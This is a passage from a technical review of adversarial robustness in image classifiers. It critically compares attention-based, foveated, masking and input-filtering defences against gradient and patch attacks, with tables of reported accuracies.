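There are two other reasons to be cautious about these results. Accuracy on clean images ranges from 67.5% to 85.1% depending on the number and size of the patches, although clean images contain no patches. Khanal and colleagues count an image as robustly classified only if the correct answer wins the vote by a wide margin. In the original voting method, such a margin proves that a patch cannot change the answer, but the proof assumes that a patch affects only the copies in which it appears. If the filter's attention map depends on the whole image, a patch could affect every copy.

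The filter also helped with accidental artefacts. A standard transformer mistook a pacemaker in a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. This is useful for medical imaging, but Gu and colleagues' experiments show that a model's resistance to accidental damage does not predict its resistance to an attacker.

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) works on tokens instead of pixels. It converts each token into a probability distribution and uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare it with the average for the same position in clean images. It then alters the most unusual tokens, usually two to eight, with a random combination of three transformations. The defence needs no retraining.

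A 40-by-40-pixel adversarial patch reduced the accuracy of an undefended ViT-B/16 on ImageNet from 80.5% to 3.6%. With the STRAP-ViT defence, accuracy was 78.8% under the same attack and 80.1% on clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that accuracy under attack stays within 2–3% of the clean baseline. This is true of many of their tests, but accuracy fell to 76.1% under another attack with a 50-pixel patch and to 73.4% with five smaller patches.

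The tables also contain errors. The results for two, three and four patches exactly match those for a different attack with a single patch, and one accuracy figure is 100.3%. The multi-patch experiments need to be repeated before anyone relies on their results.

Unlike Khanal and colleagues, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. They required the patch to look no more unusual than the most unusual token in the clean image, and optimised it to survive all three transformations. They report that accuracy fell by at most 15% from the clean baseline. If they mean percentage points, robust accuracy was at least 65.5%, against 78.8% in their main comparison and 3.6% without a defence.

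This is encouraging, but they do not give the patch size, the number of optimisation steps or a table of results, so it is hard to tell whether the defence resisted a strong attack or the search for a patch was too weak. They also rank *PatchCleanser*'s 62.1% below their own 78.8%, even though *PatchCleanser*'s figure is proven to hold against attackers who know how it works, and theirs was measured on patches made without regard to their defence.

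## Models made to look at only part of the image

A standard vision transformer receives the whole image and gives every patch some weight. A stricter test of the hypothesis about attention uses models that process only part of the image, either because the rest has been removed or because the model selects which part to process.

A model that looks at only part of an image can appear more robust for three reasons. The attacker may have fewer pixels to change. The model may sample parts of the image coarsely, which removes fine perturbations along with fine detail. Or it may choose where to look in a step that has no useful gradient, which is a form of gradient masking. The first two can help even against an attacker who knows about the defence, but they leave the model with less information about the object. Gradient masking may give no protection once the attacker finds a way around it.

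### Masks supplied from outside

Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, set every background pixel to black before classification. They used small images of ten classes of objects, cropped from MS-COCO, and of German traffic signs. MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, comes with outlines of the objects, but for the traffic signs they wrote a program to find the sign. The masks kept about 56% of the pixels in the MS-COCO images and 25% in the traffic sign images.

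For each set, the researchers trained one VGG-19, a convolutional network, on full images and another on masked images. They then attacked both networks using ten steps of PGD with a budget of eight levels. On masked images, the attack could change only the foreground.

| Images and training | Clean, full image | Clean, background removed | Attacked, full image | Attacked, background removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
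| MS-COCO, ordinary training | 79.5% | 81.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MS-COCO, adversarial training | 61.5% | 72.9% | 30.8% | 53.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 98.0% | 98.0% | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training | 89.5% | 91.2% | 55.3% | 64.6% |

Removing nearly half of the pixels barely improved the robust accuracy of the ordinarily trained MS-COCO classifier. With adversarial training, the same masks raised robust accuracy by almost 23 percentage points. Part of that gain came from the task becoming easier, since accuracy on clean images also rose by 11 points. But robust accuracy rose from about 50% to 74% of clean accuracy, so the masks did more than make the objects easier to recognise.

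Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from having fewer inputs, citing Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √d rule. Under that rule, keeping 56% of the pixels should reduce vulnerability by a quarter, and keeping 25% should halve it. The results for ordinary training fit the rule, because the traffic signs, whose masks removed more, gained more. With adversarial training, contrary to the rule, the MS-COCO images gained more than twice as much as the traffic signs. One possible reason is that MS-COCO backgrounds are more cluttered and hinder adversarial training more.

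A mask also shows the classifier the object's outline, which the attacker in this test could not alter. The outline is obvious against a black background and can rule out many kinds of traffic sign by itself, so a network can learn to rely on it.

The results are therefore an upper bound on what masks can achieve, as Vaishnavi and colleagues acknowledge. In a working system, a program would have to find the object after the attacker had changed the image. Most such programs are neural networks, which attackers can also fool. An attacker might make the program cut away part of the object or keep an area of background that holds a perturbation, neither of which is possible with a perfect mask.

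Masking the background removes both its content and the attacker's access to those pixels. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, tested these two effects separately. He fine-tuned three copies of ResNet-18 on 700 MS-COCO images, using the full image, a box around the object, or the object alone on a dark background. On 300 test images, their clean accuracy was 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. The network trained on objects alone was the most robust under the fast gradient sign method and five-step PGD, even when the attacker could perturb the dark background. Its robust accuracy rose further when Borji deleted the part of the perturbation that fell on the background. Both effects seem to help, although the test was small and the attacks were weak. Borji describes his result as an upper bound.

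The gain from cropping alone is harder to interpret. Borji tested ImageNet classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and cluttered scenes. Cropping the images to hand-drawn boxes around the objects raised ResNet-152's accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of two levels, from 2.4% to 10.6%. But cropping also raised the classifiers' accuracy on clean images by 20 to 30 points, so much of the improvement may come from the objects being easier to recognise.

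An experiment by Luo, Boix and colleagues in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) helps to explain why removing the background does so little for some undefended models. They computed perturbations for whole images, then applied only the part inside a box around the object or only the part outside it. The inside part lowered accuracy about as much as the whole perturbation, while accuracy with the outside part was about 40 points higher. Most of the harm therefore came from pixels that a mask would keep. The background can still be used for an attack, and optimising only background pixels can do more harm than reusing the outside part of a whole-image perturbation. Gu and colleagues' adversarial squares worked well on transformers even when placed in a corner.

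A model can also compute its own mask. *BARReL* (2022), by Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, tested this on programs that learn to play Atari games from the screen. An attention module in an early layer estimates a map of which regions matter, and the defence multiplies the layer's input by this map to suppress the rest. When the researchers attacked every frame with a budget of about 13 levels, the average score in Breakout was 6.3 with the defence and 1.5 for the best program without it. That undefended program scored 96.8 when nobody attacked it. In Space Invaders, the defence made almost no difference (170 against 166.5). The attacker did not know about the multiplication step, so even these modest gains may shrink under an adaptive attack.

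### Cropping the image around the object

Luo and colleagues' main proposal was to crop the image around the object and enlarge the crop to the network's input size. They called this foveation, after the fovea, the small area of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The term more often means sampling an image finely at one point and more coarsely away from it, but their crops are equally sharp throughout.

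They reasoned that a network trained on objects of many sizes and positions will still recognise an object after the image is cropped. The network has had no such training on perturbations, so a crop that moves and enlarges a perturbation may weaken its effect. To test this, they attacked three convolutional networks with the smallest perturbation they could find that pushed the correct class out of the network's five highest-ranked answers. The table shows how often the correct class was among those five.

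| Input to the network | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 78.4% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Attacked image | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Attacked image, cropped to a hand-drawn box | 78.0% | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| Attacked image, three crops chosen by a program | 70.8% | 78.8% | 81.6% |
| Box attacked directly | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Box attacked directly, then shifted slightly | 76.8% | 83.3% | 81.5% |

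The last two rows give results for an attack that Luo and colleagues computed on the cropped object. This attack worked as well as the one on the whole image, but a slightly different crop restored most of the accuracy. They concluded that a defender can always avoid the attack by choosing a crop that the attacker did not use.

That conclusion is too optimistic for two reasons. First, a perturbation that is only just large enough to cause an error is easy to disrupt. With perturbations of a fixed size that people could barely see, crops improved accuracy by 30 to 40 points instead of restoring nearly all of it. Second, an attacker who knows that the defender will use one of ten crops can optimise the perturbation over all ten, much as Brown and colleagues optimised a sticker over many positions and sizes. An L∞ budget makes this easier, because changing pixels outside one crop does not use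 up the budget inside it. The attacker's only difficulty is that changes to pixels shared by overlapping crops must work in several positions at once.

The crop leaves the attacker fewer independent values to change. A crop half the width and half the height of the image contains only a quarter of the original pixels. But the attacker can still change each of those pixels by the full budget, and enlarging the crop spreads each change over about four input pixels. The main benefit in Luo and colleagues' experiment probably came from the mismatch between the attacker's crop and the defender's.

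### Glimpse models and hard attention

A glimpse model processes a sequence of small image regions and chooses each one itself. *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern design to a 2014 model. One part of the model turns a chosen location into a small input, or glimpse. Other parts process the glimpse, store information from the glimpses so far, choose the next location and produce the answer. Choosing a location is a form of hard attention and has no useful gradient, so designers often train this step by reinforcement learning.

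FoAViS takes log-polar glimpses, which sample the image along rings around the point of fixation, with wider gaps between rings farther out. The samples form a grid with angle along one axis and the logarithm of distance along the other. For example, if a 128 × 128 image is sampled on rings with radii of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 pixels, with 32 samples on each, the model receives 192 samples instead of 16,384 pixels. Half of the samples come from within eight pixels of the centre, which is about 1.2% of the image's area.

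This sampling leaves the attacker far fewer values to control, but as with downsampling, an informed attacker can still change each one by the full budget. The attacker also needs to know where the model will look. This can be easy for the first glimpse, which in FoAViS is always at the centre.

Hassler and colleagues note that two glimpse models, Saccader (2019) and FoveaTer (2021), process the whole image first and then select locations from the resulting features. FoveaTer runs a shallow convolutional network over the image to get a 14-by-14 grid of feature vectors, keeps those near the fixation point and averages the more distant ones. A perturbation anywhere in the image can therefore affect which location the model selects next, as in the hard version of *Show, Attend and Tell*.

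Stricter models use only the glimpses they have taken, but an attacker can still influence where they look. Each glimpse affects the choice of the next, so altering the first can lead the model away from the object. Standard PGD cannot optimise this effect, because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the chosen location the same. A proper test would need a smooth approximation of the choice or a gradient-free search.

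### Repeated soft attention

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) built a model that applies soft attention to the image several times in sequence, so gradients can pass through every step.

The model runs a modified ResNet-152 over the image once to get a 28-by-28 grid of feature vectors. It splits each vector into a key of 32 numbers and a value of 2,016 numbers, and adds a code for the location to both. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then produces four queries. For each query, the model applies ordinary soft attention to all 784 locations and gets a weighted average of their values. The recurrent network uses these averages to update its memory and produce four new queries. After the last step, the model computes its answer from the memory. The first four queries are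 the same for every image, because the recurrent network has not yet received anything from the image.

Zoran and colleagues trained all their models adversarially against ten-step PGD attacks, each aimed at a random wrong class with a budget of 16 levels. They then tested the models on ImageNet using the same kind of attack with more steps.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100 steps | Robust accuracy, 1,000 steps | Attack success rate, 1,000 steps |
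|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 70.7% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 55.8% |
| 2 looks | 72.3% | 40.1% | 34.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 looks | 72.5% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| 8 looks | 72.1% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| 16 looks | 72.5% | 44.2% | 38.7% | 48.2% |

Zoran and colleagues describe a "computational race" in which a defender can counter a stronger attack with more looks. The figures support this only up to about four looks. Going from four to 16 raised robust accuracy under the longest attack by 0.7 points and did not lower the attack success rate. The first two looks brought just under half of the total gain over ResNet-152. Some of that gain may have come from the model's finer final grid, which has 28 by 28 locations instead of a regular ResNet's 7 by 7.

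More thorough adversarial training improved robustness by a similar amount. Training on 30-step attacks instead of ten-step ones raised accuracy against 1,000-step attacks from 29.5% to 36.2% for ResNet-152 and from 38.7% to 46.1% for the 16-look model. Accuracy on clean images fell by seven to eight points for both models. The best earlier ImageNet defence, a network with layers that filter noise from its features, scored 43.4%, which is 2.7 points below the 16-look model. All of these models were adversarially trained, so the experiment does not show whether repeated attention would help without such training.

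The attacks also aimed for a specific wrong class. When any wrong class counted as a success, 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 16 levels reduced the attention model's accuracy to 9.8% and ResNet-152's to 6.3%. With a budget of four levels, their accuracies were 46.8% and 39.7%.

Zoran and colleagues checked for gradient masking in several ways. An attack that estimates the gradient by trying random changes did less damage than PGD; it would probably have done more if the model's gradients had been masked. Plots of the loss around attacked images were also smooth. The researchers then replaced PGD's sign-based steps with Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step for each pixel. With 250 steps, robust accuracy fell from 46.7% to 36.8% for the attention model and from 37.6% to 26.4% for ResNet-152. The PGD results had therefore overstated the robustness of both models by about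 ten points, but the attention model was still the more robust of the two.

Zoran and colleagues suggest that the attention model is harder to attack because it combines evidence from large areas, so the attacker has to make coordinated changes across the image. Some of their attacked images support this. When an attack made the model classify a wallet as a beaver, the perturbation contained a recognisable beaver's head, while the perturbation for ResNet-152 had no visible structure. Recognisable shapes appeared often but not always, and were more common halfway through training than at the end. The model's advantage cannot come from having fewer pixels to attack, because its convolutional network reads the whole image and its attention gives every location a positive weight.

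Other perturbations changed where the model attended. In one image, the attacker wanted the model to answer "bloodhound". Some of the four attention maps stayed on the main object, but others moved to background branches that the attack had made look slightly like a dog, and the model gave the wrong answer. Attention helped the attacker here because the model could base its answer on a small area of background instead of the object.

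### Blurring the edges of vision

Retina-like sampling keeps the centre of vision sharp and reduces detail elsewhere. Reddy and colleagues proposed one such method in 2020. It resamples the image most densely at the point of fixation and less densely with distance from it. Shah, Kashaf and Raj compared it with their own method, R-Blur, in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

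R-Blur adds random noise to the image, then makes a colour copy and a grey copy. It blurs the colour copy more strongly with distance from the fixation point and mixes the two copies, giving the blurred grey copy more weight towards the edges. The fixation point is random during training. At test time, a second network predicts where a person would look and selects five points in turn.

Shah and colleagues attacked the models with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. The table gives robust accuracy for R-Blur and an undefended ResNet at budgets of about half a level, one level and two levels. Ecoset contains photographs from 565 everyday classes.

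| Image set | ResNet: ½, 1 and 2 levels | R-Blur: ½, 1 and 2 levels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56%, 18%, 0% | 84%, 77%, 57% |
| Ecoset, ten classes | 27%, 2%, 0% | 81%, 70%, 44% |
| Ecoset, all classes | 3%, 0%, 0% | 44%, 26%, 6% |
| ImageNet | 0%, 0%, 0% | 35%, 18%, 2% |

R-Blur greatly improved accuracy under attack at small budgets, but on ImageNet the improvement almost disappeared at a budget of two levels, half the usual one. Its accuracy under attack was up to 33 points higher than that of Reddy and colleagues' method. Adversarial training protected better against attacks, but R-Blur coped better with ordinary damage such as noise and blur.

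The more likely cause of the gain is coarser sampling, since both the blur and the loss of colour contributed to R-Blur's robustness. R-Blur's network also had to learn from images that lacked fine detail, which is different from blurring the input of a model trained on sharp images. Using several views of each image does not explain the gain. Shah and colleagues tested a ResNet that averages its answers over five rotated, shifted or sheared copies of the image, and its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 7% at half a level and zero at one level.

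Random noise and selected fixation points could both interfere with an attack, so Shah and colleagues took several measures to avoid gradient masking. Running Auto-PGD for more than 25 steps lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy also fell steeply at larger perturbation budgets, which is reassuring because a model with masked gradients might appear robust even to large perturbations. An attacker could still try to steer the fixation points. Because the second network draws each point at random from a map of likely locations, this would take a separate objective that raises the map's values in a chosen place. Lovisotto and colleagues used a similar objective for attention scores.

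### Selecting tokens inside a transformer

In July 2026, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. Their model, the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), adds two steps to every layer of a DeiT transformer. The first uses small convolutions to combine each token with its neighbours at three scales. The second computes two scores for each token and selects it if the first score is higher. Only selected tokens take part in attention. During training, a penalty keeps the share of tokens selected close to a target.

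Akkaya and colleagues report that FDT improves adversarial robustness by 27%. This is a relative gain, from an average accuracy of 26.3% for DeiT-S to 33.3% for FDT with a target of 50%. The average covers 12 attacks and one test with random noise. The table compares this average with results for two of the attacks, each with ten steps and a budget of eight levels, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

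| Model | Tokens selected | Clean accuracy | Average of 13 tests | Auto-PGD | Attack with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 100% | 80.9% | 26.3% | 8.9% | 0.9% |
| FDT, target 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 32.5% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| FDT, target 50% | 56% | 81.9% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| FDT, target 30% | 37% | 80.0% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| FDT, target 20% | 29% | 75.4% | 45.9% | 46.7% | 16.6% |

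FDT reached an average of 32.5% without dropping any tokens, so token selection accounts for less than one of the seven points. The rest came with the convolutions, which also raised accuracy on clean images. Selecting fewer tokens had a much larger effect. At a target of 20%, accuracy under Auto-PGD was more than five times that of DeiT-S.

That increase is also the result most likely to reflect gradient masking. Akkaya and colleagues computed their attacks on the model as it runs after training, when each token is either selected or not. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the selection as it was, so the gradient contains no information about how to change it. The attacker could optimise the content of the selected tokens but could not deliberately make the model drop the object or select a patch of background. Akkaya and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the selection step in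 training, but not in the attacks.

Differences between the attacks add to this concern. At a target of 20%, accuracy was 46.7% under Auto-PGD but 16.6% under an attack with momentum that had the same budget and number of steps. Since an attacker can choose the method that works best, robust accuracy is at most 16.6%. Likewise, it is at most 3.1% for the 50% model that produced the headline figure, compared with 0.9% for DeiT-S. Some of the other attacks were weak. One had a budget of about 25 levels but took only five steps of two levels each, and another took a single step.

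FDT also does not discard the tokens it leaves out of a layer's attention. They pass unchanged to the next layer, which may select them. The convolutions also mix neighbouring tokens before each selection, so a dropped token can influence a selected one next to it. The attacker therefore keeps some influence over nearly the whole image. An attack optimised through the selection step would show how much of the gain at low targets is real.

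### Human-like vision and robustness

Many of these designs imitate the human eye, on the assumption that a model that sees more like a person is harder to fool. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested this assumption on 118 existing models, and Hoak and colleagues later extended the study to 144. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and hybrids, some with adversarial training.

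Hoak and colleagues took each model's scores from Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare models with biological vision. Some tests compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and others compare its answers with people's. A third group measures performance on tasks such as recognising distorted images. They then ran AutoAttack with small budgets, so that the models would not all score zero. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each group's average score accounts for.

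| Type of test | Budget of ¼ level | Budget of ½ level | Budget of 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Performance on engineering tasks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

At a perturbation of one level, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, none of the three relationships was statistically significant. A model's average similarity to human vision is therefore almost useless for predicting its robustness, even at this small budget.

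Some individual tests predicted robustness better. Robust models processed textures more like the primate brain did, and in the 118-model version they also tended to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Models that could recognise objects without their overall structure were less robust. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' explanation that relying on fine patterns makes a model easier to attack. But the study only compares existing models, so it cannot show that making a model more sensitive to shape would make it robust.

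Hoak and colleagues left out seven models whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated these models' robustness. Shah and colleagues had compared R-Blur with the same kind of first layer.

Robustness does not guarantee human-like vision either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) studied four ImageNet classifiers with adversarial training, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers, with ten judging each picture.

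Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each person's choice. Individual scores could still have differed, but none of the four classifiers did clearly better than the others. People agreed with each other far more often, and the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

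Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, since the researchers designed these pictures to make robust models disagree. When the researchers also took confidence into account for the original four classifiers, they found a weak match with human judgements for the two convolutional networks but not for the two transformers.

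## Filters tested against attackers who do not know about them

Most tests of image filters are non-adaptive, meaning that researchers compute an adversarial image on the unprotected model, then filter and classify it. Some real situations resemble these tests. A perturbed image may circulate in public before it reaches a service that compresses or shrinks it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who posts perturbed photographs of ordinary scenes online, where other people download them for use in their own requests. A transfer attack is similar if the attacker prepares the image on a public model and doesn't know how the target's operator processes uploads.

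A filter also removes detail from clean images, which usually far outnumber attacked ones. A defender therefore has to weigh the accuracy gained under attack against any loss of accuracy on clean images, which several studies do not report.

### Five filters on ImageNet

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) compared five filters on ImageNet photographs. They attacked ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean images correctly. Two of the filters were simple. One compressed the image as a JPEG at quality 75 out of 100, and the other reduced each colour value to three bits. Bit reduction came from feature squeezing, the method of Xu, Evans and Qi, who also detected attacks by checking whether filtering changed the model's answer.

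The other three filters alter the image more:

- **Cropping** takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-pixel image, enlarges each to full size and averages the model's predictions.
- **Total variation minimisation** keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that still roughly matches them. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a smooth image has little of it and a speckled one has a lot.
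- **Quilting** replaces each 5-by-5 piece of the image with the most similar piece from a database of a million pieces of clean photographs. None of the attacker's pixels remain, although they still influence which pieces the filter chooses.

Guo and colleagues first put the filters in front of the ordinary ResNet-50. Without a filter, nearly all the attacks succeeded. Cropping restored the correct answer on 40–60% of attacked images, while total variation minimisation and quilting did so on 30–40%. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues attributed part of cropping's lead to ordinary training, which already includes random crops and so made the network more tolerant of cropping than of the other filters.

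They then trained a new ResNet-50 on filtered images for each filter. The table gives accuracy with the filter in place. The attacks include DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Guo and colleagues scaled all the perturbations so that their L2 norm was about 6% of the image's. For an image of medium brightness, that is typically about eight levels per colour value.

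| Filter | Network the attacker used | No attack | Fast gradient sign | Repeated fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quilting | Ordinary | 70.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 64.1% |
| Quilting | Retrained | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Cropping | Retrained | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variation | Retrained | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |

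The attacker ignored the filter in every row. With quilting, perturbations computed on the ordinary network lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points, but those computed on the retrained network lowered it by 30 to 39. Much of the protection in the first row therefore came from using a network that the attacker had not targeted. JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defences when the attacker used the retrained network.

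Even after retraining, the filters also lowered accuracy on clean images by six to eleven points from the ordinary network's 76%. Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to remain useful against informed attackers, because both involve random choices and are hard to compute gradients through. Later attackers found ways around both the randomness and the difficulty of computing gradients.

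### Enlarging an image by one pixel

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried a much milder filter. They enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a 331-pixel black square. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The networks needed no retraining.

They tested the filter on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, so accuracy without a filter or an attack was 100%. The filter reduced it by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. The table gives results for Inception-v3, a convolutional network. It includes a separate test on 500 images, which Xie and colleagues attacked at 330 pixels and then enlarged by one pixel. It also includes a filter that only changes the brightness of the whole image, by up to 32 levels.

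| Attack | No filter | Random size and position | One pixel larger | Random brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% | – | 99.6% |
| Fast gradient sign, 2 levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 56.2% | 34.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 99.4% | 79.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.8% | 34.5% |

Enlarging an image from 330 to 331 pixels removes almost no detail, yet it undid nearly all the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Xie and colleagues suggest that multi-step attacks fit the exact network and image alignment so closely that they stop working when either changes.

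Another reason, as with Luo and colleagues' crops, is that a minimal perturbation leaves the wrong answer only slightly ahead of the right one. Changing the brightness restored 79.4% of the answers after DeepFool, even though it neither moves nor blurs the perturbation. It did almost nothing against the fast gradient sign method, which uses its whole budget. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, changing the brightness restored only about a third of the answers, while resizing restored nearly all of them, so alignment seems to matter as well.

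Guo and colleagues' results also suggest that filters work less well against larger perturbations. When they enlarged the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations, their filters restored the correct answer far less often, even though those filters changed the image much more than Xie and colleagues' did.

Random resizing did well in a 2017 competition that tested each defence against 156 attacks. Xie and colleagues added random resizing to an adversarially trained network and averaged its predictions over 30 random versions of each image. Their entry classified 92.4% of the attacked images correctly and came second out of 107. The same network without resizing scored 77.3% and would have come 56th.

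### JPEG and JPEG2000

A stronger perturbation needs heavier compression. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3. The researchers set the compression strength by how much it altered the attacked image. The table shows this alteration as a typical change per pixel value, converted from decibels.

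| Typical change made by JPEG | Single-step attack, 5 levels | Single-step, 10 levels | Single-step, 20 levels | Many-step attack, 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 22.1% | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 7 levels | 36.9% | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 levels | 50.2% | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 14 levels | 49.9% | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 18 levels | 37.9% | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

The compression setting that gave the highest accuracy changed pixels by about 10 levels when the single-step attack had a budget of 5, by 14 when the budget was 10 and by 18 when it was 20. Stronger compression lowered accuracy again, probably because it removed more of the object than of the perturbation. Light compression hardly helped against the many-step attack.

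JPEG2000 represents the image with wavelets instead of JPEG's separate 8-by-8 blocks, so it doesn't create visible block edges. When both formats altered the image by the same amount, neither was consistently better. JPEG2000 did better at the greatest compression the researchers' software allowed. With JPEG2000 files of about 5 kilobytes, accuracy was 42.8% to 63.4% under the four attacks, compared with 22.9% to 47.5% for JPEG files about twice that size.

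The study does not report accuracy on clean images after compression. It is presumably at least 63.4% for the smallest JPEG2000 files, since the model reached that accuracy on attacked images, but such heavy compression could still reduce accuracy by a large amount.

### Filters on transformers and convolutional networks

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested whether the same filters work equally well on different architectures. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten models classified correctly. Three models were plain vision transformers, three were convolutional networks and four were hybrids, which process local detail before or alongside the main transformer. Among the hybrids, ViT-Res starts with a ResNet, T2T-ViT gradually merges neighbouring tokens, and TNT runs a small transformer inside each patch.

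They tried six filters:

- a median filter with a 3-by-3 window
- JPEG at quality 65
- a crop that removes two pixels from each side and rescales the image
- total variation minimisation
- non-local means, which replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from the surrounding area
- a colour filter that mixes the red, green and blue values with random weights

In the AutoAttack test, the hybrids made fewer errors after filtering than the plain transformers or the convolutional networks. These results are averaged over budgets of one, two and four levels. A second test used ten steps of PGD with a budget of four levels. The table gives the error rates for this second test, so lower is better for the defender.

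| Model | No filter | Median | JPEG | Crop | Total variation | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (plain) | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.8% | 97.4% | 62.0% | 43.8% |
| ViT-B (plain) | 99.5% | 97.2% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 58.5% | 35.9% |
| ViT-L (plain) | 98.8% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 93.7% | 58.6% | 33.2% |
| ViT-Res (hybrid) | 100% | 96.7% | 57.5% | 98.1% | 34.1% | 12.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 (hybrid) | 99.9% | 58.1% | 25.0% | 74.7% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
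| T2T-ViT-24 (hybrid) | 99.6% | 52.3% | 23.9% | 67.4% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| TNT-S (hybrid) | 99.7% | 80.7% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98.7% | 61.4% | 27.9% | 86.8% | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 98.4% | 56.3% | 22.5% | 81.8% | 25.4% | 29.4% |
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 99.6% | 94.1% | 73.8% | 99.4% | 57.7% | 55.0% |

Median filtering and JPEG gave the plain transformers little protection. JPEG lowered ViT-B's error rate by only 9 points, compared with 71 for ResNet-50 and 76 for T2T-ViT-24. The hybrids' advantage over convolutional networks was less consistent than in the AutoAttack test. The two T2T-ViT models had error rates close to those of ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 for most filters, while TNT-S had higher error rates than both convolutional networks with the median filter and with JPEG.

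Aldahdooh and colleagues' explanation is that median filtering, JPEG and cropping mainly affect fine detail, which plain transformers depend on less. Shao and colleagues' experiment with coarse and fine perturbations supports this, and the results for non-local means are consistent with it. This filter looks for similar patches in an area 23 pixels wide, so it can average away broader patterns than a 3-by-3 median can. It reduced ViT-B's error rate from 99.5% to 35.9%.

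Other results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Aldahdooh and colleagues split the perturbations into coarse and fine patterns and found that those for ResNet-50 were mostly coarse, while those for plain transformers were spread over the whole range. On that evidence, JPEG should have helped ResNet-50 less than the plain transformers, but it helped more. VGG16 is purely convolutional but gained almost nothing from the median filter. The plain transformers were also the only models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so training may account for some of the difference.

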